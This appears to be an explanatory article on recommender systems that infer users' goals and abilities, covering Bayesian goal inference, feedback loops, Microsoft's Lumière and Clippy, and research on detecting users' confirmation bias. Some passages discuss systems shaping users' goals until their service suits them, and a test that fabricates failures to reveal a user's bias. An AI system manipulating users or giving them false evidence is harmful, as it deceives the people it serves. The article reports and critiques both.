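# AI systems that tailor advice to what they infer about the user

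## How a system estimates what a person wants and can do

A recommender is any system that chooses which items, actions or answers to present to a person. Video feeds and shopping sites are familiar examples, but a word processor that offers a tip is also a recommender, and so is a chatbot that chooses one of many possible answers. Some recommenders, such as bestseller lists, show everyone the same thing. Others estimate what each person is trying to do, or is able to do, and tailor their advice to that estimate.

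People rarely tell a system exactly what they want, and for many tasks they could not even if asked. The system therefore bases its estimate mostly on behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, abandoned menus and the wording of a request. Psychologists and computer scientists have a fairly standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, but its simplest form assumes that the observer does not interfere. A recommender's advice can change what the person does next, so the behaviour it observes is partly a result of its own advice.

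### Wanting to and being able to

Suppose an app suggests a recipe to a woman every Tuesday, and this Tuesday she skips it and orders a pizza. She may have a report to finish by midnight, which is an intention (also called a goal), meaning what a person is trying to achieve now. She may like pizza better than anything she could cook, which is a preference, meaning how a person ranks outcomes over a longer time than one intention. Or she may never have learned to make the sauce, which is a limit on her capability, meaning what she can do without help, including skill, knowledge and physical ability. The app records the same skip in every case, but she needs an easier recipe next week if she couldn't make the sauce, and the same recipe again if she was only busy.

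Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, put wants and abilities into one formula. The utility of taking action a to reach state s is the reward of the state minus the cost of the action:

U(a, s) = R(s) − C(a)

Seeing someone act shows an observer only that the reward was worth the effort. A girl who climbs a wall for a cookie may love cookies, or may find walls easy to climb. To tell which, the observer needs to know something else about her tastes or her abilities, and the experiments show that five- and six-year-olds can already use such knowledge. The children learned that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of the puppets could climb a tall box. Both puppets took the cookie when the two treats were on a short box, and the cracker when the cookie was moved to the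 tall box. Although the puppets had behaved identically, 12 of 16 children named Cookie Monster as the one who could not climb. Only he had a reason to climb for the cookie, because Grover liked the cracker just as much. In another experiment, the children had to find out whether a puppet could climb, and 14 of 16 put its favourite treat on the tall box.

Few recommenders run a test like that. Many inference methods assume that the person could have taken any option on the list. If the woman cannot make the sauce, the recipe was never among her options, and the app will wrongly infer that she dislikes it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses mistakes about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, such a mistake shifts the system's estimate strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

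### From actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the standard method. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and gives each one a prior, its probability before any evidence comes in. For each goal, the observer then works out the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that goal would take the action just seen. Bayes' rule combines the two:

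P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all goals)

The result, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next action. A single action rarely reveals the user's goal, because several goals can produce the same activity on a screen, as *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) points out.

The likelihood of an action depends on the person's surroundings as well as their goal. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked spots, A, B or C, and asked which it was heading for. When the dot went round an unbroken wall, people rated A and B about equally likely, because the shortest path to either ran that way. When the wall had a gap but the dot still took the same path, they rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A recommender's suggestions are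 also part of the user's surroundings, so they affect what can be inferred from the user's actions.

Language models do not automatically update their estimates of a user's preferences as Bayes' rule prescribes. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a simulated traveller gives fixed weights to price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the traveller wanted. An untuned model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. A model trained on the traveller's true choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, agreed 84% of the time. This comparison favours the second trained model, because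 it learned from the same assistant used to score it.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in *BayesBench* and found errors in how much the models changed their estimates in response to new evidence. When given results from a biased coin, the smaller models changed their estimates too little, and the larger ones often changed them too much, becoming too certain. Larger models were also better at inferring what type of film-watcher someone was from past ratings, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the person's next rating. Both teams used open models from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest current chatbots.

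### Choices with noise in them

People do not always take the best option, and the likelihoods have to leave room for that. The usual device is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model, which *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces to work by Luce in 1959. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it in this form:

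P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected value of choice c, and β is a number that sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by one unit, the person chooses at random when β = 0, picks the better option 73% of the time when β = 1, and picks it about 95% of the time when β = 3. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows, which is roughly how people behave.

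The model only roughly describes how people behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are often systematic, not random noise. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, for example, and misjudge small probabilities. They also note that in some cases no simple rule for interpreting behaviour can separate a person's wants from their biases. The model also leaves out effort, since the probability of a choice depends on how good it really is, not on how hard that was to find out. A system with no separate account of capability will tend to attribute a person's fumbling to a low β or to a different goal.

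### Decisions that follow one another

Choices usually come in sequences, and the standard model of such a sequence is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that once the current state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next one.) It also has a reward function, which gives each outcome a number that the decision-maker tries to maximize. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and each stroke lowers the reward by one point.

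A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation, such as which club to use from the sand. The horizon is the number of future steps that count in the choice. A myopic golfer counts only one step, and hits the ball as close to the hole as possible even if that leaves it behind a tree. Many models have no cut-off and instead multiply a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. An observer inferring what a person wants also needs to get the person's horizon right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled people who choose the immediate reward, among other departures from rationality, and found that an observer with the wrong model of the departure is poor at inferring what the person wants.

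A recommender faces its own decision process, which *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) formalizes for an assistant that can only advise. The assistant's actions are pieces of advice, and the person who receives them is part of the environment they change. Its reward function is the person's own, which it has to infer. A company could instead reward its system for clicks, and the mathematics would have the same form.

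### Advice that comes back as evidence

A feedback loop arises when advice changes behaviour and the system then treats that behaviour as evidence about the person. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes a cycle in which the system recommends, collects responses, retrains on them and recommends again. In the paper's example, one viewer likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to show both a drama. Both rate it highly, so the system shows them more drama and eventually infers that their tastes are identical.

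In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users. Although the users' preferences were fixed, repeatedly retraining the recommender on behaviour it had already shaped made users act more alike, without a matching gain in how much they valued what they chose.

*The Lumiere Project* (2013) describes an Excel prototype that inferred users' goals by Bayesian methods and led to Microsoft's Office Assistant. Suppose a similar helper is estimating whether a user wants a chart, with prior probability 0.6, or a pivot table, which groups and totals data, with prior probability 0.4. Without help, a user who wants a chart opens the chart menu with probability 0.8, and a user who wants a pivot table opens it with probability 0.2, perhaps while looking for the right command. If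 the user opens the menu, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the chart and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the pivot table. The probability that the user wants a chart is therefore 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86.

Suppose the helper had suggested that menu. The suggestion raises the first figure to 0.9 and the second to 0.7, since people who are unsure where to look tend to try what the program offers. The products become 0.54 and 0.28, and the probability of "chart" is only 0.66. A helper that does not account for its suggestion still uses the old figures and gets 0.86. The gap widens if the suggestion and the response recur, with the goal fixed and each response independent given that goal.

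| What the user does after the suggestion | P(chart) if the helper ignores its suggestion | P(chart) if it allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the menu once | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Opens it twice | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Opens it three times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Does not open it, once | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Someone who wants a pivot table will follow three suggestions in a row about 34% of the time (0.7 cubed). The uncorrected helper estimates that chance at 0.8% (0.2 cubed), so it becomes nearly certain, wrongly, that the person wants a chart, which gives it a reason to suggest the chart menu again. In the last row, one refusal outweighs four acceptances for the corrected helper, because people who want a chart seldom refuse.

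### What the correction needs

The corrected helper cannot get the values 0.9 and 0.7 from a log full of suggested openings. It needs advice that varies independently of the user's goal, such as suggestions withheld at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of variation in a study of about two million Netflix users. Its model, a relative of the Boltzmann formula, takes the value of each title to each viewer and adds a bonus if Netflix recommended it. The study separated taste from the bonus by using the random exploration that Netflix builds into its recommendations. The model's predictions of which titles viewers switch between had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a separate randomised experiment. The paper estimates that recommending a title to an average viewer triples the chance that the viewer watches it.

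The Netflix model gives every viewer the same bonus for a given title in a given position. In the spreadsheet example, that simplification would cause a large error. The suggestion raises a chart-seeker's odds of opening the menu from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. Applying the same factor to someone who wants a pivot table gives a 0.36 probability of opening it, when the true probability is 0.7. After the person opened the suggested menu three times, the helper would estimate a 0.96 probability that they wanted a chart, which is most of the way back to the uncorrected figure. De Peuter and Kaski's model lets the response to advice vary more. The person first picks an action unaided, then compares it with the advice and switches with a probability that depends on how much better the advice looks. The assistant learns the person's wants and biases together from these reactions, though so far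 only in simulations.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error about what the person wants, provided it falls on exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that if behaviour responds smoothly to wants, in a sense they define, the expected error about wants grows at most in proportion to the error about behaviour. They consider the first case contrived, but it seems slightly less so for a recommender, because its data come from the items it suggests.

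These corrections assume that the user's goal is fixed, but advice can also change the goal. The user who came for a pivot table may look at the chart menu three times and decide that a chart would do. In one version of Baker and colleagues' model, the goal may change after any action, with a fixed probability. That version could infer that the user now wants a chart, but it cannot attribute the change to the advice, because the probability of change does not depend on what anyone suggested. The Netflix model has a similar gap. It computes a viewer's current taste from past viewing, so a show that someone watched last month because Netflix recommended it counts as evidence of their taste this month.

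People using a chatbot sometimes work out what they want only during the conversation, which, according to *DiscoverLLM* (2026), gives the assistant more influence over the intention that forms. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, argue that it then becomes impossible to know whether a system served its users well or changed them until its service suited them. The spreadsheet log would show the same three suggestions, three openings and finished chart in either case.

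## Microsoft's Office helper

The spreadsheet helper in the example above is a much simplified version of a real one. In 1993 a group at Microsoft Research began the Lumière project, which aimed to infer what people were trying to do in office software and offer suitable help. The group showed the Office division a prototype for Excel in January 1994, and three years later its descendant went on sale as the Office Assistant in Office '97. Most people remember the Assistant as Clippy, the animated paperclip that was its default character.

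### From a goal to an offer of help

In *The Lumière Project*, a paper that dates from 1998, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (2013) set out the design as an influence diagram. Such a diagram uses arrows to show which uncertain quantities affect which others, and includes a decision and a measure of how good the outcome is. In Lumière's diagram, the user's goal is the task at hand, such as making a chart, and the user's need is whatever information or automatic action would save time or effort in reaching that goal. Needs depend on both the goal and the user's competence with the software, so two people who both want a chart may need different help, and one may need none. Competence depends on the user's background and on any help they have already had.

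Other arrows run from these hidden quantities to things a program can observe. Needs affect what the user does with the mouse and keyboard, and the words of any question they type. Goals affect the state of the document, such as whether it contains a chart. The system uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible need from these observations. It should then choose the action with the highest expected utility for the user, taking into account the action's benefit under each possible need, the probability of that need, and the action's drawbacks.

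The main drawback of offering help is that it interrupts the user, so Lumière also estimated the probability p that the user would welcome help at that moment. Suppose a welcome tip saves 30 seconds and an unwelcome one wastes 10. The tip is worth offering if 30 × p is greater than 10 × (1 − p), which means p must be above 0.25. If an unwelcome tip breaks the user's concentration and wastes 90 seconds instead, p must be above 0.75.

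The researchers experimented with cost-benefit calculations to set this threshold, but they also let users set it. Horvitz's web page about the work, *Lumiere Project*, describes a slider in the help window that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". When p passed the threshold, a small window appeared. If the user ignored it, it showed a brief apology and closed, and the system did not offer help again until its list of likely topics had changed.

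### Pauses, menus and undone commands

Lumière took several kinds of behaviour as signs that a user might need help:

- searching through several menus, or clicking on things that do nothing
- pausing suddenly after a burst of activity
- undoing a command, or closing a dialog box without using it
- lingering over one object or passage
- doing something the long way when a shortcut exists

None of these is conclusive. A user may pause because they are stuck or because the phone rang, and the model included distraction as an alternative explanation. The researchers based the probabilities on experts' judgement and were still working on learning them from records of real use when they wrote the paper. In one demonstration, the help window appeared after a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

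The system gave older evidence less weight because users' goals change. For some actions, the experts set how long the evidence kept its full weight and how quickly it decayed afterward. They could express the decay rate as a half-life counted in user actions. With a half-life of ten actions, an undone command would have half its original effect on the probabilities after ten more actions, a quarter after twenty, and eventually none.

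Competence changes more slowly, so the prototype kept a profile of the user between sessions. The profile recorded which key tasks the user had completed and which help topics they had read, and the system used it to adjust its estimate of what they needed. Both records are imperfect measures of competence. Someone who completes a chart by following the program's instructions may be unable to make another alone.

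### The experts behind the screen

Early in the project, the team ran a study to find out how well people could do the same job. They gave Excel users of varying skill a set of tasks and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help. The help actually came from a human expert in another room, out of earshot, who could see the user's screen but did not know what the tasks were. The expert typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor next to the user's own. Users and experts talked aloud as they worked, and the team filmed them.

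The experts could infer goals this way but found it hard. They were usually unsure what the user wanted and whether advice would be worth the interruption. Sometimes they suddenly recognised the goal after a period of confusion.

Users read mistaken advice carefully and often took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental, and many began trying the features it mentioned. The expert then saw the user working with the feature the expert had guessed they needed, which Horvitz and colleagues call "false confirmation". This encouraged the expert to send more advice of the same kind, which led the user further from the task.

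The experts made the same mistake as the uncorrected spreadsheet helper even though they knew exactly what advice they had sent, so a record of past advice is not enough to prevent it. Lumière's influence diagram, as the paper describes it, has no direct arrow from an offer of help to the user's next action. Giving old evidence less weight over time would not have solved the problem either, because every feature the user tried on the expert's advice was new evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or the frequency of false confirmation, so the study is good evidence that the loop can happen but little evidence of how common it is.

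With practice, the experts got better at avoiding the problem. They learned to offer advice less often, which also let them learn more from what users did unprompted. They broke their advice into small, easily understood steps, so a user on the wrong path would presumably notice sooner. They also made the advice conditional, in the form "if you are trying to do x, then...".

Conditional advice states the expert's guess about what the user wants, which gives someone with a different goal a reason to ignore it and makes the user's response more informative. In the spreadsheet example, 70% of people who wanted a pivot table followed the suggestion, so the probability that a user who followed it wanted a chart was only 0.66. If conditional wording cut that 70% to 30% without affecting people who wanted a chart, the probability would rise to 0.82. The paper does not report a test of the three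 remedies, so how much each one helped is unknown.

### What reached the product

The Office Assistant covered far more ground than the prototype, but with a much simpler model of the user.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office '97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of help | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
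| Record of the user's competence | Kept between sessions | None |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed on their own |
| Unrequested help | Offered when its estimated value to the user was high enough | Offered by separate, simpler rules |

The last row matters most for Clippy's reputation. The Bayesian part of the Assistant gave its results only when the user asked for help. The Office team added what Horvitz calls a "relatively simple rule-based system" to bring the character forward with unrequested tips. He writes that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan because they expected the tips to distract people. They hoped later versions would use their own method for deciding when to interrupt, along with windows that users could simply ignore.

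Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, tells the product team's side in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F∗cking Clown*, titled after Bill Gates's name for the character. In his account, the hardest part was deciding when the helper should step in, and the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. He was hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian work later told a magazine that the helper's problems came from using too little of that work.

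The researchers' account of what caused the interruptions is more convincing. They write in their paper that the product left out their method for timing unrequested help, so Clippy's bad timing isn't evidence against that method. This doesn't show that the method would have worked. The paper has no figures for how often the prototype guessed correctly, and Sinofsky's point about scale is serious, since the prototype handled about 40 problems in a single program.

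### The letter offer

Sinofsky considers one feature "the mistake". When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant appeared with the message "Looks like you're trying to write a letter."

The guess about the user's intention was probably right nearly every time, but the rule got the user's need wrong. In Lumière's diagram, a need depends on both goal and competence, and most people who have typed "Dear Ms Lopez" can finish the letter without help. The Assistant kept no record of competence, so it could not distinguish someone's first letter from their five-hundredth. One Harvard student quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* complained that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". Conditional advice would not have helped him much, because it protects people from a wrong guess about their goal, and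 the Assistant had guessed correctly that he was writing a letter.

People who accepted the offer had a different problem. Word opened a step-by-step form, which Sinofsky calls an incredibly complicated wizard, and most of its options went unused. Better inference about the user would not have fixed this failure of product design. Leaving out the competence profile was also a design choice, but it made the inference worse.

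### How users received it

Early tests gave little sign of how much users would come to hate the character. *Hardcore Software* describes frequent praise in usability sessions and focus groups, though technically minded people often wanted to turn the character off at once, and the team added settings that let them. By 1998 Microsoft was asking Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor whose research had influenced the character, for evidence that it could be improved. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Nass compares users' hatred of it to what people feel for mortal enemies.

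Some users found Clippy helpful and even entertaining, according to The Harvard Crimson's account of Swartz's research. The Crimson reported that Swartz blamed both the idea and its execution for Clippy's unpopularity, with its offer to help write letters as the main fault. Swartz's Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, also found that a character's appearance and manners affected how people responded to it. *End-user adoption of animated interface agents in everyday work applications*, by Serenko, Bontis and Detlor, surveyed 261 people who knew such characters. People were more willing to use them if they found them useful and enjoyable, and those keenest to try new technology tended to enjoy them less.

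Microsoft (2001) announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, which came out that May. A product manager said the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary. Users could still turn the Assistant on until Microsoft dropped it in the 2007 release of Office. Microsoft's developer reference page, *Assistant Object*, lists the feature as deprecated in that release.

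Clippy combined unrequested advice, poor timing and an intrusive character, so its unpopularity alone can't show which of these people minded. In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko tested unrequested advice without the poor timing. Forty-nine students edited a document in an unfamiliar text editor, with help from a paper manual or a talking animated face controlled by a hidden person. For some students the face only answered questions. For others it also volunteered tips, under strict rules such as suggesting each command only once and never suggesting one the student had already used or asked about.

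Of the 15 students who received these tips, 12 liked them, although they disliked Clippy as much as everyone else did. Among the 18 whose assistant only answered questions, just four liked the idea of adding tips. The tips didn't make anyone measurably faster. The task also made it easy to guess what users needed, because someone who has just copied a passage will nearly always want to paste it. Still, the result suggests that people don't object to advice merely because they didn't ask for it.

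Bad guesses may not have been the main irritation either. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance* (2004), Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone gave one group of students unrequested tips, half of which were irrelevant. That group rated the tips 4.2 out of 7 for usefulness, against 4.6 in the group whose tips were all relevant. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about ten students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Four participants said Clippy was worse than the experimental assistant because its text box demanded their attention, while they could ignore a voice and keep working. That complaint would apply even when Clippy guessed correctly.

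The students' tolerance makes it harder to improve a helper by watching how its users react. One student who received irrelevant tips suggested that he might have been "fumbling with the keys" and given the computer the wrong impression. In another group, the assistant answered two in five questions wrongly, and students often decided that they had phrased the question badly or spoken too quietly. But some students who received only relevant tips thought some were irrelevant, often because the advice came just after they had done the job the long way.

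## A biased user whose behaviour hides what they want

The students in the experiments with hidden helpers sometimes misjudged the tips they received. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what a system can learn from someone who always misjudges results.

The user chooses repeatedly among options that succeed or fail with fixed but unknown probabilities. For example, a student might decide each evening whether to reread her notes or test herself. A session succeeds if she remembers the material, but she sometimes misjudges whether it succeeded. A study app can observe which method she picks but not whether it worked.

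The student has beliefs about how often each method succeeds. Each evening she draws one plausible success rate for each method from those beliefs and picks the method with the higher draw, a rule known as Thompson sampling. She usually picks the method that looks best but sometimes tries one she is unsure about. Afterwards she correctly applies Bayes' rule to update her beliefs, but her perception of what happened is distorted and she treats it as accurate.

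### A fixed misperception

In the simpler of the paper's two models, the distortion never changes. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ therefore seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose rereading really works 20% of the time and self-testing 60%. A student with u = 1 and v = 0.5 notices every success but mistakes half her failures for successes. To her, rereading seems to work 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6) and self-testing 80% (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8).

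| Bias | Rereading seems to work | Self-testing seems to work | Method she comes to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (u = 1, v = 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | Self-testing |
| u = 1, v = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Self-testing |
| u = 0.5, v = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| u = 0.3, v = 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Rereading |

Biechy and colleagues prove that a biased user facing the true rates μ makes choices with the same probabilities as an unbiased user facing the rates ν. The two users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probabilities for their first choice. Whichever option they pick, they are equally likely to perceive a success, so their updated beliefs and next choices also have the same probabilities. The same argument applies for any number of rounds.

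The bias is therefore not identifiable, meaning that it can't be determined from the data the system can observe, however much it collects. An app that initially assigns a 50% probability to the student being biased will still assign 50% after a thousand evenings. In simulations of six combinations of biases and success rates, with 500 rounds per run, a trained classifier distinguished the two kinds of user with 49.5% to 50.3% accuracy.

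How much this matters depends on the bias. When u is greater than v, the options keep their true order, so an app that recommends whatever the student seems to prefer will still recommend self-testing, and will only be wrong about how well each method works. When u is less than v, the order reverses and the app will recommend the worse method.

Randomly withholding suggestions, which helped the Netflix study separate taste from the effect of a recommendation, would not help here. It changes how often the student tries each method but not how she perceives the results. It would help if the app could see the real results, for example by quizzing her a week later and comparing her scores with her choices. A simulated observer with access to real results did learn which users were biased. Biechy and colleagues exclude this information because deployed systems often lack it. They also exclude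 the user's own reports because a model that relies on them may reinforce the bias.

### The confirmation trap

In the second model, the user has a confirmation bias that grows as she becomes more confident in an option. She perceives every success correctly, but if she expects an option to succeed at rate m, she registers each failure with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, she registers at most 25% of failures when she expects the option to work half the time, and at most 1% when she expects it to work 90% of the time.

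Suppose the student initially prefers rereading. Each session that she perceives as a success raises her confidence, which makes her less likely to notice the next failure and less likely to try self-testing. Both probabilities shrink so quickly that their sum over infinitely many sessions is finite, so there is a positive probability that she never notices a failure and never tries self-testing. Biechy and colleagues call this a confirmation trap. Their proof requires that the user's initial beliefs give the other options little chance of being nearly perfect, since otherwise she will eventually try one.

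The harm can be measured as regret, the number of successes a user can expect to lose compared with always choosing the best option. An unbiased user's regret grows more and more slowly, but a user stuck on a worse option loses the same amount on average every round. In one simulation, four options had success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had 17 times the regret of unbiased ones, and about 46% of the 4,000 biased users had got stuck on the first option. These users began by expecting that option to succeed two-thirds of the time and the others a quarter of the time, so the figures apply to people who already favoured it.

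Ordinary inexperience is less of a problem. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider users such as a film viewer who is still discovering which genres they like. If the viewer's average regret per choice falls towards zero, a system can assume that the latest choice is the best one, and its own average regret will fall towards zero too. It still can't reliably learn how much better that choice is than the others. A trapped user's average regret doesn't fall towards zero, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

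### Making an option fail

The proposed solution is for the system to pick an option the user is confident in, make it fail several times in a row, and see whether she chooses it again. An unbiased user will notice the failures and switch to another option, while one with strong confirmation bias will perceive them as successes and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures identifies the bias with arbitrarily small error, provided the user starts out confident enough that the bias hides nearly all the failures.

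In the strict version, the system also forces the user to keep choosing the option throughout the run. In the gentler version, she chooses freely and the option fails only when she picks it, so an unbiased user can switch away early. In simulations, the strict version reached 95% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with its guaranteed upper limit of 260, and the gentler version did so after 27. Unbiased users experienced an average of 16.1 forced failures in the strict version and 9.6 in the gentler one.

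These results are for an extreme bias. The users began by expecting the option to succeed five times in six, and with C = 0.01 and p = 2, a biased user would at first register about three in every 10,000 failures. With C = 4, she would at first register about 11% of them. The strict test then took 24 rounds, and the gentler one did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds. Someone who overlooks nearly nine failures in ten may therefore still notice too many for the gentler test to work.

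The test can also fail completely. A student with a fixed misperception of u = 0.5 and v = 0 overlooks half her successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. She perceives forced failures as an unbiased user does, so they reveal nothing about her bias. If v is above zero, she will mistake some forced failures for successes and her behaviour may reveal the bias, but Biechy and colleagues do not work out how reliable such a test would be.

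Their two main results concern different biases: they prove that watching fails for a fixed misperception, and that forced failures work for strong confirmation bias. They acknowledge that nobody has shown whether watching alone can reveal confirmation bias, so their conclusion that systems must intervene to tell informed preferences from biases goes further than their proofs. One case does look hard to resolve by watching, because a user stuck on one option makes the same choices as an unbiased user whose favourite option never fails.

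### A language model as observer and user

Biechy and colleagues also tried Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, as the observer. With only users' choices as input, its accuracy was between 48.8% and 50.7%, no better than guessing. With a record of forced failures added, its accuracy after 256 rounds rose to 68% for the strict test and 55% for the gentler one.

The model's confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. At best, after 50 rounds of the strict test, it scored a randomly chosen biased user higher than a randomly chosen unbiased one 92% of the time. The best result on the gentler test was 77%. The model could often rank users by how biased they seemed, but it was poor at choosing the score above which to call a user biased.

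In another experiment, the same model played the user. The researchers gave it a track record that made it more or less confident in an option, told it that the option had just failed, and asked it to report the result. It reported these failures as successes more often as its confidence rose, up to 35% of the time when it expected a success rate of 0.83. It never misreported a real success. This resembles confirmation bias, but is much weaker than the forced-failure test requires. The best fit to the model's answers was C = 36, far above the value of 4 at which the gentler test had already stopped working. None of these experiments involved people.

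### What the test does to the person

Forcing an option to fail gives the user false evidence about it. In the simulated strict test, an unbiased user's estimate of the option's success rate would fall from 83% to 23% after 16 forced failures, even though the option was as good as before. A biased user who saw all 16 as successes would become 95% confident in it.

It may also misclassify real people. The student might keep rereading after a run of failures because years of experience had given her good reason to trust rereading, or she might stop because the app annoyed her. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that fabricating outcomes should be "strictly prohibited". They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with counter-evidence they can check. A quiz on last week's material would qualify, and it would correct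 the student's beliefs as well as the app's inferences about her.

Another suggestion is to compare many users who face the same options, so that the system tests only the few it cannot classify. This works only if there is a limit on how much the options' success rates vary between users. Otherwise, a population of biased users can look exactly like a population of unbiased users in different circumstances.

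### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Biechy and colleagues assume that the user wants successes and reasons correctly from what she perceives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why such assumptions are needed in an earlier paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. They prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal this division, even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

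*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Two explanations fit his behaviour. The obvious one is that he wanted to meet the deadline and underestimated the work. The other is that he wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

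The usual response would be to choose the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they find that several absurd explanations are very short. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. A sensible explanation seems to need more detail, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. A reversed explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and plans exactly backwards, is about as short as the sensible one.

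The claim that sensible explanations are longer is the weakest step in the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it only as a conjecture. One objection is that similar reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. But physicists can test many of their theories by prediction, whereas the sensible and reversed explanations predict identical behaviour. Even if the sensible explanation is shorter, the difference is only a couple of minus signs, which is little basis for deciding what someone wants.

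Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned from observation. Economists use such assumptions to separate people's rewards from their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two: that the rewards are already known, or that people's expectations match the true probabilities. The user with confirmation bias violates the second assumption.

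Shah and colleagues tested how well a system can infer what biased people want using only modest assumptions. They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids, inferred what each person wanted, and measured how much of the available reward a system could collect by acting on that inference. Assuming perfect rationality gave 67% on average, and assuming noisy rationality gave 80%. Learning the bias from tasks where the goals were known gave 90%. Learning it without known goals, but starting from the assumption that people are nearly rational, gave about 86%. Without that starting assumption, the figure fell below 3%. The learned planners were also imprecise, giving about 87% for people with no bias, compared with 98% for an exact planner.

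In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) denies that his result makes preferences unknowable. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let a system interpret everything people have written about them. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for examples to separate. He thinks anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, is formally very close to a matter of taste.

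Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect only one of the two. This could help with impulsive clicks that people later regret, but it would not help the student in the confirmation trap, who chooses to reread every evening and would sincerely recommend it.

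## Video and social feeds that predict why people came

A video site can assume much less about what its user wants than the study app in the last section, which could assume that the student wanted to remember her material. When someone opens YouTube's home page, the site has to fill it before they have typed or clicked anything. These choices matter because recommendations account for more than 70% of watch time on YouTube and Netflix, according to *Behavioral Insights — Rather Than More Data — Can Improve AI-Driven Recommendations* (Gilbert, 2025).

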